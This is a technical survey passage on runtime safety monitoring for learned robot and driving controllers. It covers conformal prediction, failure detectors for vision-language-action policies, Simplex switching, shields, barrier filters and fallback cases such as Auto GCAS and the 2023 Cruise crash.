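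Small physical changes can use up much of the permitted error rate. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box, carry it past a human inspector and put it down. Zhao and colleagues moved the box's starting area by 1 cm along each of two axes and estimated a distance of 0.051 between the old and new scores, about a quarter of the permitted error rate of 20%. In a version of the F-16 example, they raised the standard deviation of the altitude noise from 3 to 3.5 feet and estimated a distance of 0.142. The ordinary direct method then fell short of its 80% target, but the robust version reached it.

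The estimates required runs from the changed conditions, which developers usually don't have in advance. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to simulated drone swarms. They acknowledge that the limit is often unknown in practice, so engineers treat it as a setting to tune. If the chosen limit is wrong, the guarantee may not hold.

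Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tries to reduce the required limit. A diffusion model, a type of generative network, produces examples of how the changed environment might behave, so the robust margin has to cover only the difference between those examples and reality. The resulting plans stayed safe under several kinds of change in a simulator, but the guarantee still depends on a bound on that difference.

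Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such limit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate δₜ after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target δ of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the margin. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one failure.

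The average error rate approaches the target for any data, but this can take many steps. If the working rate starts at δ, the average over T steps can exceed the target by up to (δ + γ)/(γT), which is 21/T for these settings. After 200 steps, the guarantee therefore allows an average error rate of up to 20.5%, compared with the target of 10%. It takes 2,100 steps to guarantee that the average is at most one percentage point above the target.

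*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A monitor could meet it with an infinite margin on nine steps out of ten and a margin that is too small on the tenth. More realistically, the failures may cluster in the few seconds when the vehicle is in danger.

Later variants address both problems. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter stretches of time and does not require knowing how fast conditions are changing. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) weights each failure by its harm, so the margin widens more after a dangerous failure than after a trivial one, though the weighting still responds to failures that have already happened.

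### Monitoring safety instead of familiarity

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use adaptive conformal prediction to monitor the safety rule directly, without first deciding whether an input is familiar. Their motivating example is a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the cart's movements often differed greatly from those in training, but the controller still frequently kept the pole upright.

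The monitor forecasts the vehicle's next five states from its last five, and uses the forecast to predict the robustness of the rule "stay at least this far from every obstacle". It raises an alarm if the predicted robustness is below an adaptive margin. Five steps later, it computes the actual robustness and updates the margin.

Wide margins cause false alarms, so Lin and colleagues added incremental learning. The monitor saves stretches of driving that it forecast badly. The developers group these by similarity and train an extra forecaster for each group. The monitor then uses whichever forecaster best matches the current motion.

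They tested the design on two simulated vehicles. One was a small-scale race car that drove around a square of corridors 1.5 m wide using 21 laser distance readings, five of which were missing in the hardest sensor-loss test. The other was a race car whose controller had trained with one other car on the track and was tested with up to five. In the table, recall and precision refer to predicted violations, and warning is the average number of steps between alarm and violation, with a maximum of five.

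| Method | Five readings missing: recall / precision / warning | Up to five other cars: recall / precision / warning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no margin | 0.48 / 1.00 / 2.9 | 0.82 / 0.71 / 4.2 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 / 3.1 | 0.90 / 0.67 / 4.5 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 / 2.8 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 4.1 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 / 3.1 | 0.97 / 0.54 / 4.9 |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 / 4.8 | 0.98 / 0.59 / 4.9 |

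With five readings missing, the adaptive margin predicted no more violations than the ordinary one. Nearly all the improvement came from the retrained forecasters, which suggests a better forecast can matter more than a better margin. With extra cars on the track, the adaptive margin raised recall, but almost half of its alarms were false. Incremental learning recovered only a little of the lost precision.

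The robust method's low recall is surprising because its margin cannot be smaller than the ordinary margin when both use the same calibration data. Its guarantee also did not apply. Lin and colleagues estimated that the shift in every test exceeded their permitted 10% error rate, so no finite robust margin would have been valid.

The adaptive method's average error rate stayed within its theoretical bounds, but those bounds were loose because the small car's runs lasted at most 200 steps. The monitor's predictions of no violation also suddenly became less accurate in difficult places, such as sharp corners.

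The experiment favoured the monitor in two ways. The monitor received the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle, whereas on a real road a perception network might miss an obstacle. The extra forecasters were trained on recordings made in the changed conditions, so they could not have helped the first time a vehicle lost five laser readings.

### When the margin changes what happens next

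The monitors in these tests only observed. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes control from the learned controller if the worst case within the forecast's conformal bounds would break the rule. Such interventions change the data on which the error rate depends.

Under the adaptive rule, a series of avoided collisions could make the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. If the monitor correctly predicts a collision and the car brakes in time, the actual gap is larger than the forecast gap, so the update counts the step as a success and narrows the margin slightly. Developers could exclude those steps from the update, but they would then lose the data from the most dangerous moments.

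A planner that uses the margin to keep its distance from people causes a similar problem. If a robot passes pedestrians more closely, they may step aside, and calibration data from before the change no longer describe their behaviour. The margin depends on how people move, which depends on the robot's plan, which depends on the margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this circle by changing the plan in stages. At each stage, the new margin is

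r = q + M,

where q is the conformal margin measured under the current plan and M is the most that the next change of plan can add to the scores. If q is 0.8 m and the change can add at most 0.2 m, the robot uses a margin of 1 m, then collects new data before changing its plan again.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* applies a similar correction to groups of agents that update their margins while reacting to one another. Both methods need a bound on how strongly other agents will react. Engineers may be able to calculate this bound for robots whose software they control, but for pedestrians and human drivers they would have to estimate it from observed behaviour.

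## How can a learned policy that issues actions directly be monitored?

Some robots and experimental cars use a single network, called a policy, that turns camera images directly into motion. Developers usually train it by imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy the actions of human demonstrators. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes an instruction in words and can attempt many tasks.

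A monitor has less to check when a learned policy issues actions directly. A policy for a robot arm, for example, usually doesn't produce a list of detected objects that a written rule could refer to. An action that differs from the demonstration also isn't necessarily wrong, since a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Failures also take time to develop. A gripper may close slightly too early, so that the object slips and the arm reaches the shelf empty. Researchers therefore usually label a whole attempt as a success or a failure, and count a failure as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at any point during the attempt.

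Vision-language-action models (VLAs) often fail. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for them, reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks seen in training and 30–60% on new ones.

### Disagreement between successive plans

Most of these policies plan several actions ahead. For example, a policy might output the next 16 movements, execute 8, and plan again from a new image. The last 8 movements of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) treats persistent disagreement between these overlapping parts as a sign of failure.

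Comparing just two plans can mislead, because a generative policy draws each plan at random from a learned distribution. If half its plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, two draws will disagree half the time even when nothing is wrong. Agia and colleagues' method, STAC, therefore compares whole distributions:

1. At each planning step, draw a batch of plans.
2. Measure the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of this batch and the previous one.
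3. Add the distance to a running total.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that about 95% of successful calibration runs stay below.

In one test, two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. Across both conditions, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. Three detectors, which measured how unfamiliar the images were, flagged every successful run with an altered box.

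STAC works less well when a policy sticks to a bad plan. In tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted steadily off course, it caught only 44% of the failures.

Drawing many plans also takes time, especially with large models. In *SAFE*'s experiments, drawing ten plans instead of one slowed two VLAs by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. With ten plans, STAC's AUROC on held-out test tasks was 0.85 for one VLA and 0.48 (about chance) for the other.

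Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the extra draws by comparing only the robot's current plan with its next one. They divide the disagreement by the robot's speed, because a given mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. They then smooth the result d:

sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 dₜ.

If d jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score is 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten. A single change of plan therefore barely raises the score, but the monitor reacts slowly to a lasting problem. Seligmann and colleagues add a second detector to catch some failures sooner. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its training data. Either detector can raise the alarm, and together they added 1–2% to the computing time of two VLAs.

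On a large simulated benchmark, the results depended heavily on the policy. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, 32 plans per step | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Single-plan disagreement | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Single-plan disagreement or unfamiliar features | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Adding the second detector slightly lowered this score for both policies. It improved X-VLA's result, but not π0.5's, on a measure that scores earlier alarms higher.

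### A failure score from internal features

*SAFE* trains a small network to detect failure from the policy's own features. At each step, the network converts the VLA's last-layer features into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these numbers. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones, so developers only have to label each run as a success or a failure, not mark when the failure began. If a robot drops a pot at the fourth step and the outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.3 to 1.2 at the drop and then to 2.1. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets the alarm threshold, which changes over the course of a run.

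A single detector covers many tasks. Averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, its AUROC was 0.81 on tasks in its training data and 0.78 on held-out tasks, where the best alternative reached 0.74. The detector took less than a millisecond per step. In three of the four combinations, however, the policy had been fine-tuned on the benchmark itself, so it may already have been trained on the tasks held out from the detector. This makes the held-out result a weaker test of transfer than it appears.

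Run length can also inflate such results. In many simulators, an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, while a failed attempt continues until time runs out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports medians of 13 planning steps for successes and 28 for failures on one benchmark, where counting the steps identified failures with an AUROC of 1. The count is useless as a warning because it becomes informative only once the successful runs have ended. When the study used only the first five steps of each run, its four detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63, and none was clearly better than chance, though five steps may be too few for some failures to show.

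The study did not check other published detectors. *SAFE*'s running total can only grow, so a longer run tends to get a higher score even if nothing else differs. Its time-varying threshold offers some protection by comparing a run with successful runs at the same point in time, but the AUROC figures do not use it.

Detectors of this type can also exceed their intended false-alarm rate. *RESCUE* (2026) set one to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation runs and measured 26.5% in testing. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates such detectors on runs with altered images and reworded instructions to make them more robust.

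*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps updating its monitor after deployment. Its false-alarm rate was 8–9% across several simulated test suites, compared with 8–23% for *SAFE*'s fixed threshold, but rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed together. The monitor updates its threshold only after successful runs. When it updated after every run, the high scores of failed runs pushed the threshold up, and the monitor caught 29% of failures instead of 94%. A robot outside a simulator would therefore need a reliable way to tell which runs had succeeded.

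### Learning from successful runs alone

Collecting failures can be slow or dangerous, and the next failure may look different from the recorded ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train and calibrate detectors using only successful runs. Their best detector, logpZO, works as follows:

1. Train a flow model, a type of generative network, to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise that follows a standard bell curve.
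2. During operation, convert each new observation in the same way.
3. Use the squared length of the resulting vector as the score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold calculated for that point in the task.

For 100 independent noise values, the squared length averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An observation that gives 180 is therefore very unlike the demonstrations.

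Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and most of them on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A developer would have to choose one score in advance, so these figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice. The score logpZO was the best in more than half of the simulated comparisons.

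It was also fast, taking 0.03–0.04 seconds per step, whereas STAC took 1.45 seconds with 256 plans. STAC's alarms usually came after the average successful run would have finished. Agia and colleagues had described STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a graphics processor can draw the plans in parallel, but Xu and colleagues found it too slow for their real robots.

The main weakness was false alarms in new conditions. When the real robots started with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, detectors using thresholds from ordinary runs sometimes rejected nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped, but developers can do that only for changes they know about. Xu and colleagues note that many successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable.

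*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts failures by combining how unfamiliar the robot's observations are with how uncertain the policy is about its next action. A robot that sees a new towel but still has a clear plan should therefore cause fewer alarms than it would if the monitor checked only for unfamiliar observations. The study tested only policies trained for a single task.

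*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) instead uses successful runs to fit a linear formula that estimates task progress from a VLA's internal activations. A lack of progress suggests failure. The method performed as well as or better than *SAFE* and a separate video-based judge, in simulation and on real robots.

### A second model that watches the robot

A vision-language model can judge a robot's progress from video without access to the policy. Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The times help it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. The video was essential, because GPT-4o classified every box-closing run as a failure when given only a single image.

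The judge complements STAC because it can recognise when a robot's actions are consistent but wrong. In the tests where STAC caught 44% of failures, the two together caught 93%. On a real robot that had to push a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, GPT-4o caught 9, and the combination caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. These samples are small, so even after catching 10 out of 10, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The 10 runs used for calibration were also too few for a 5% conformal guarantee.

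GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a fast failure such as dropping a glass. Agia and colleagues argue that the judge only has to catch slow failures, because STAC handles the erratic ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes sending new queries without waiting for earlier answers. This gives more frequent judgements, but each is still based on the scene as it was when the query was sent. *RAFAIL* (2026) removes the delay by using the vision-language model only in advance, to label progress and important relationships between objects in demonstrations. A separate detector learns from those labels and runs without the large model.

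Accuracy is a limit as well as speed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on judging 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, even though it could see the entire attempt before answering. The five models built to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the six general-purpose models.

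Accuracy depended mainly on what the camera showed. Judges did well when success meant an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, no model exceeded 0.60. In unclear cases, the models tended to answer "success", which is the more dangerous error for a safety monitor.

### End-to-end driving

End-to-end driving policies are a partial exception to the lack of intermediate objects. Several keep internal representations of other road users, the car's own plan and the map. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, calculate a linear risk score ℓ for each of these elements and combine the N scores into one:

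g = log[(exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_N)) / N].

If one pedestrian scores 4 and nine harmless elements score −2 each, the ordinary average is −1.4, which obscures the pedestrian's high score, while the formula gives 1.7. Liang and colleagues trained the scores to detect the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route.

In tests of three policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, the monitor caught 50%, 73% and 71% of the events with thresholds that allowed alarms on 5% of safe frames. The reported lead times count missed events as zero. Excluding those, the average warning came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead, or about 20 to 24 metres at 50 km/h. False alarms on 5% of safe frames would be too frequent on the road.

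Those thresholds were chosen on the test routes. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor caught 44% of events for one policy, while a simpler check on changes in the car's recent plans and controls caught 60%. The monitor outperformed this check on the other two policies. With fixed thresholds on a new set of 220 simulated routes, the monitor caught 69–72% of events.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) question whether a monitor needs internal features. They predicted when the driving policy VAD would plan a path that differed from a human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. Predictions from internal features had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 for predictions from the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding the internal features to these three inputs did not help.

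The second monitor has an advantage because the planned path is part of what defines this error. But internal features also added no clear benefit when the error was contact with the edge of the road, which cannot be detected from the planned path alone. Advani and colleagues used recorded drives, in which the policy's errors could not affect what happened next. Internal features might still help in other systems, but given this result, developers should compare an internal monitor with one that uses only the policy's outputs and the vehicle's state.

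Some vision-language-action (VLA) models for driving write out their reasoning before planning a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described in that reasoning. This can catch a path that continues through a junction when the written plan was to stop, but not an error present in both the reasoning and the path, such as failing to account for a pedestrian.

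### How the signals compare

The studies used different tasks and definitions of failure, so the table shows what each kind of monitor can do but does not rank them.

| Signal | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing | Added computing time | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan disagreement (STAC) | 99% with the box, 80% with the chair | 6% and 10% of successes | 9.8 s into the chair task | 1.45 s per step with 256 plans | Needs successful runs for calibration |
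| Learned failure score (SAFE) | AUROC 0.78 on held-out tasks | 26.5% in one test with a 5% target | Possibly before a person would intervene | Under 1 ms | Tested on held-out tasks |
| Successful runs only (logpZO) | About 75% balanced accuracy for the best score in each setting | Nearly all successes in some changed scenes | Usually before a successful run would end | 0.03–0.04 s per step | Needs training and calibration for each task |
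| Video judge (GPT-4o) | 77% with the box, 90% with the chair | 9% and 0% of successes | 12.9 s into the chair task | 14 s per answer | Needs a task description |
| Driving features (SRP) | 50–73% of events | 5% of safe frames | 1.4–1.7 s before the event | 2–6 ms | Tested on new routes |

Many alarms come too late to save the attempt. *RESCUE* estimated when each failing run stopped being recoverable. Every monitor it tested raised its alarm after that point in more than half of the runs where the two times could be compared. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* uses an easier standard, which requires an alarm before the fastest successful run would have finished. Its monitor met this standard in 48% of failures on one set of long tasks, compared with 39% for a version that did not update.

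### Shared blind spots and narrow evidence

A monitor that uses the policy's features can inherit the policy's blind spots, just as a detector attached to a classifier can. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. *OGAM* (2026) monitors whether a VLA's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of the image, stays on the relevant objects. Across four VLAs, it caught 87–100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful runs. In most of the failures it did not catch, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

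A separately trained judge should make different mistakes, and *FailBench* offers some evidence for this. On average, two judges shared only 28% of all the errors that either made. But a majority vote of the three best judges raised balanced accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.78, and reached just 0.55 on assembly. A different model can't recover evidence that the video doesn't show. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best judge's score by about 0.02. Force sensors might reveal whether a part is properly seated, and some of the source data sets include such readings, but *FailBench* gave the judges only images and instructions.

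Most of the evidence also comes from simulators or tabletop robot arms. Every source in *FailBench* uses tabletop arms with two-fingered grippers, and none includes a humanoid or a mobile robot. The chair-pushing test used a real mobile robot, but for only 20 test runs. *SAFE*'s real-robot experiment had 780 runs over 13 tasks, all on one type of arm. For end-to-end driving, the warning times come from CARLA, where the policy's mistakes affect what happens next but the traffic and camera images are simulated.

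## What should the system do when the monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm helps only if the system can respond in time and the response makes things safer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, therefore recommends that engineers assign every monitored condition a required response, a deadline and someone with the authority to resolve the event.

### How much time there is

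Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m. If fog limits visibility to 80 m and a stationary car appears at that limit, the moving car must start braking within 5 m, which it covers in about 0.17 s. In that time, the software has to process the image, the monitor has to raise the alarm and the brakes have to respond.

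| Delay before braking (s) | Impact speed from 108 km/h (km/h) | Highest speed from which the car stops in time (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 101 |
| 1 | 62 | 92 |
| 2 | 92 | 76 |

The rain detector that Cai and Koutsoukos tested took 0.9 s on average to respond, which is too long to avoid an obstacle at the edge of the fog. Such a detector is more useful for detecting the fog itself, because the car can then slow down before an obstacle appears.

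### Switching to a verified controller

In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over from the learned one while recovery is still possible. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The learned controller can remain unverified because it operates only while the verified controller could still recover the system. Engineers call this and similar designs runtime assurance.

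The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. The monitor therefore needs a safe set, which contains only states from which the backup can keep to the safety rule indefinitely. For the car in fog, this set is d ≥ v²/12, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in m/s.

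At each step, the monitor

1. predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to,
2. allows the action if that state is in the safe set,
3. applies the backup's action otherwise.

A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because the monitor allows an action only if the system will still be in the set afterward, and the backup controller also keeps the system in the set. The proof assumes that the monitor has the correct current state and an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

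For complicated vehicles, engineers often can't compute the safe set in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at rest. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the requirement for a verified backup with checks during operation. If the backup fails to produce a safe new plan, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

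The learned controller can also fail by producing its output too late. Neural networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems, where delays vary widely. Nesti and colleagues put the network in one isolated part of a chip and the monitor and backup in another, so the backup can take over when an output misses its deadline. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the backup would recover. The rover's surroundings were too varied for that, so its monitor used limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles.

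### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield blocks actions that could make violating a safety property unavoidable. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers compute a shield from a safety property written in temporal logic and a model of the environment. They treat operation as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. The shield permits every action after which the system can still avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

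Suppose a warehouse robot moves in whole squares and can change its speed by at most one square per step. It is moving at two squares per step, with three free squares before a wall. If it accelerated to three, it would reach the wall without a collision, but it could then slow only to two and would crash in the next step. The shield therefore blocks acceleration. It allows the robot to keep its speed, since the robot could then move two squares, then one, and stop. A monitor that only checked the trace for violations would not raise an alarm until the crash.

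A complete shield has to store which actions are safe in every reachable state, which is impractical for large environments. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version that analyses the next few decisions during operation. The analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so this version suits a robot that can pause until it finishes, but not a car on a motorway.

In an uncertain environment, the robot may have no action that guarantees safety. A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of satisfying the safety rule is too low. If two actions have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, an absolute threshold of 0.95 would block both. A threshold set at 90% of the best available probability, here 0.81, would allow the first, so the robot could still act, but with a 10% risk of breaking the rule.

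### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter can adjust an action instead of replacing it. The usual method relies on a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If the vehicle's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under action u, the filter picks the u that

minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

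where u_des is the action the learned controller requested. The first term of the inequality is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Deep inside the safe set, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. On the boundary it is zero, so h may not fall at all and the vehicle stays in the set.

For the car in fog, let h = d − v²/12, the distance that would be left after full braking. Acceleration u changes h at the rate −v − vu/6. With α(h) = h/2, the inequality becomes

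u ≤ −6 + 3h/v.

Suppose the learned controller keeps commanding a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² at 30 m/s. The table compares the filter with a Simplex switch at three distances.

| Distance (m) | h (m) | Filter's action (m/s²) | Simplex action (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 105 | 30 | −3 | 1 |
| 75 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

If the controller had already requested −4 at 105 m, the filter would have left the action unchanged. A steeper α would make the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

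The hard part is finding a suitable h. The distance d alone would not work, because acceleration changes distance only through speed, so u would disappear from the inequality. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own programs on robots over the internet, uses these filters to prevent collisions. A simple model of the robots' motion is enough there, which makes the safe set easy to find.

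### Repeated switching

When a vehicle is near the edge of the safe set, Simplex may switch rapidly between controllers. The learned controller accelerates, the backup brakes, and control returns to the learned one. The vehicle stays safe throughout in the idealised model, but in a real vehicle this switching can wear out parts and jolt passengers. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make the system unstable.

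One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for taking over and returning control. For example, the backup could take over when h falls below 5 m and return control only when h exceeds 20 m. A latched design keeps the backup in control until some other condition is met, such as a person's approval. Both remedies reduce switching but keep the vehicle in its less capable mode for longer.

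Sources disagree about whether barrier filters avoid chatter. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the filters eliminate it because their output varies smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) lists chattering as a disadvantage of safety filters. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still oscillate with noisy measurements and delayed brakes. Jäger and colleagues keep the Simplex switch but give a mobile robot several verified controllers, with conditions for switching safely between them, which enlarges the region in which the learned controller may operate. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

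### Stopping, and vehicles that cannot stop

Many road vehicles respond to a serious fault by seeking a minimal risk condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of stopping on the road shoulder. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, not the lowest possible risk. A car stopped on a railway crossing, for example, could still be hit by a train.

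A system's last resort may be the response with the least evidence to support it. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system checks each recovery manoeuvre before starting it and monitors for new hazards while carrying it out. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes, but braking does not carry the same assurance as a manoeuvre that passed.

Stopping a robot may leave its task half finished. *Physical AI* (2026) considers a robot carrying a mug towards a restricted area. A monitor can block the motion, but the robot is still holding the mug and needs a suitable surface and a clear approach to put it down.

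An aeroplane cannot stop safely in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending the backup manoeuvre in a loiter circle clear of obstacles, though fuel limits how long this remains safe. Two dangers can also require incompatible responses. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, one design avoids the ground first and may break the airspace rule. A planner that handles both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop.

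Handing control to a person takes time too. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) built monitors for a taxiing aircraft that predict when its camera network will let it stray too far from the centreline. They chose how far ahead the monitors predict based on how long the contingency plan takes. If a driver needed five seconds to take over, a car at 30 m/s would travel 150 m in that time, almost twice the visibility in the fog example. A handover can therefore deal with slowly worsening conditions, but not with an obstacle that has just appeared.

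### A fallback that works: ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters is a Simplex design with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It compares the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

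*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground, with 24 deaths. On its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and states that it can prevent 98% of deaths in such crashes. The laboratory is one of the system's developers, but the 2016 rescue is hard to dispute because the pilot was unconscious.

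The task is easier than driving in some ways. Terrain does not move, and AFRL notes that the system relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, so it does not have to recognise anything in a camera image.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing, aerial refuelling or a failure in a supporting subsystem. To find out when a recovery would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Under the resulting standard, a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

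Hobbs and colleagues explain that this caution was essential for trust. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false recovery. Drivers would likewise soon ignore a monitor that raised a false alarm every few seconds, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail. The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the fallback. Reopening lift doors unnecessarily causes a delay of a few seconds, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

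### A fallback that did harm: the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Koopman reconstructed the events from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped within 1.8 seconds, with her underneath. About 0.05 seconds later it moved off again and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

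The car's second movement was its fallback response. According to Cruise, the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over.

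A cruder check limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the car slowed to a stop when it detected that it was not moving as expected. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. It never recognised that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. Waiting can block traffic, which Cruise's cars had already been criticized for, and Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the design. But a short obstruction is acceptable when the car may have hit a person. Cruise later updated its software and recalled 950 vehicles.

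### When the fallback relies on the same perception

The Cruise car chose the wrong fallback because it misidentified what it had hit. *Physical AI* warns more generally that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the fallback. If the car in fog fails to detect the stationary vehicle, the Simplex monitor, the shield and the barrier filter would all let it continue at full speed, even though their proofs are correct.

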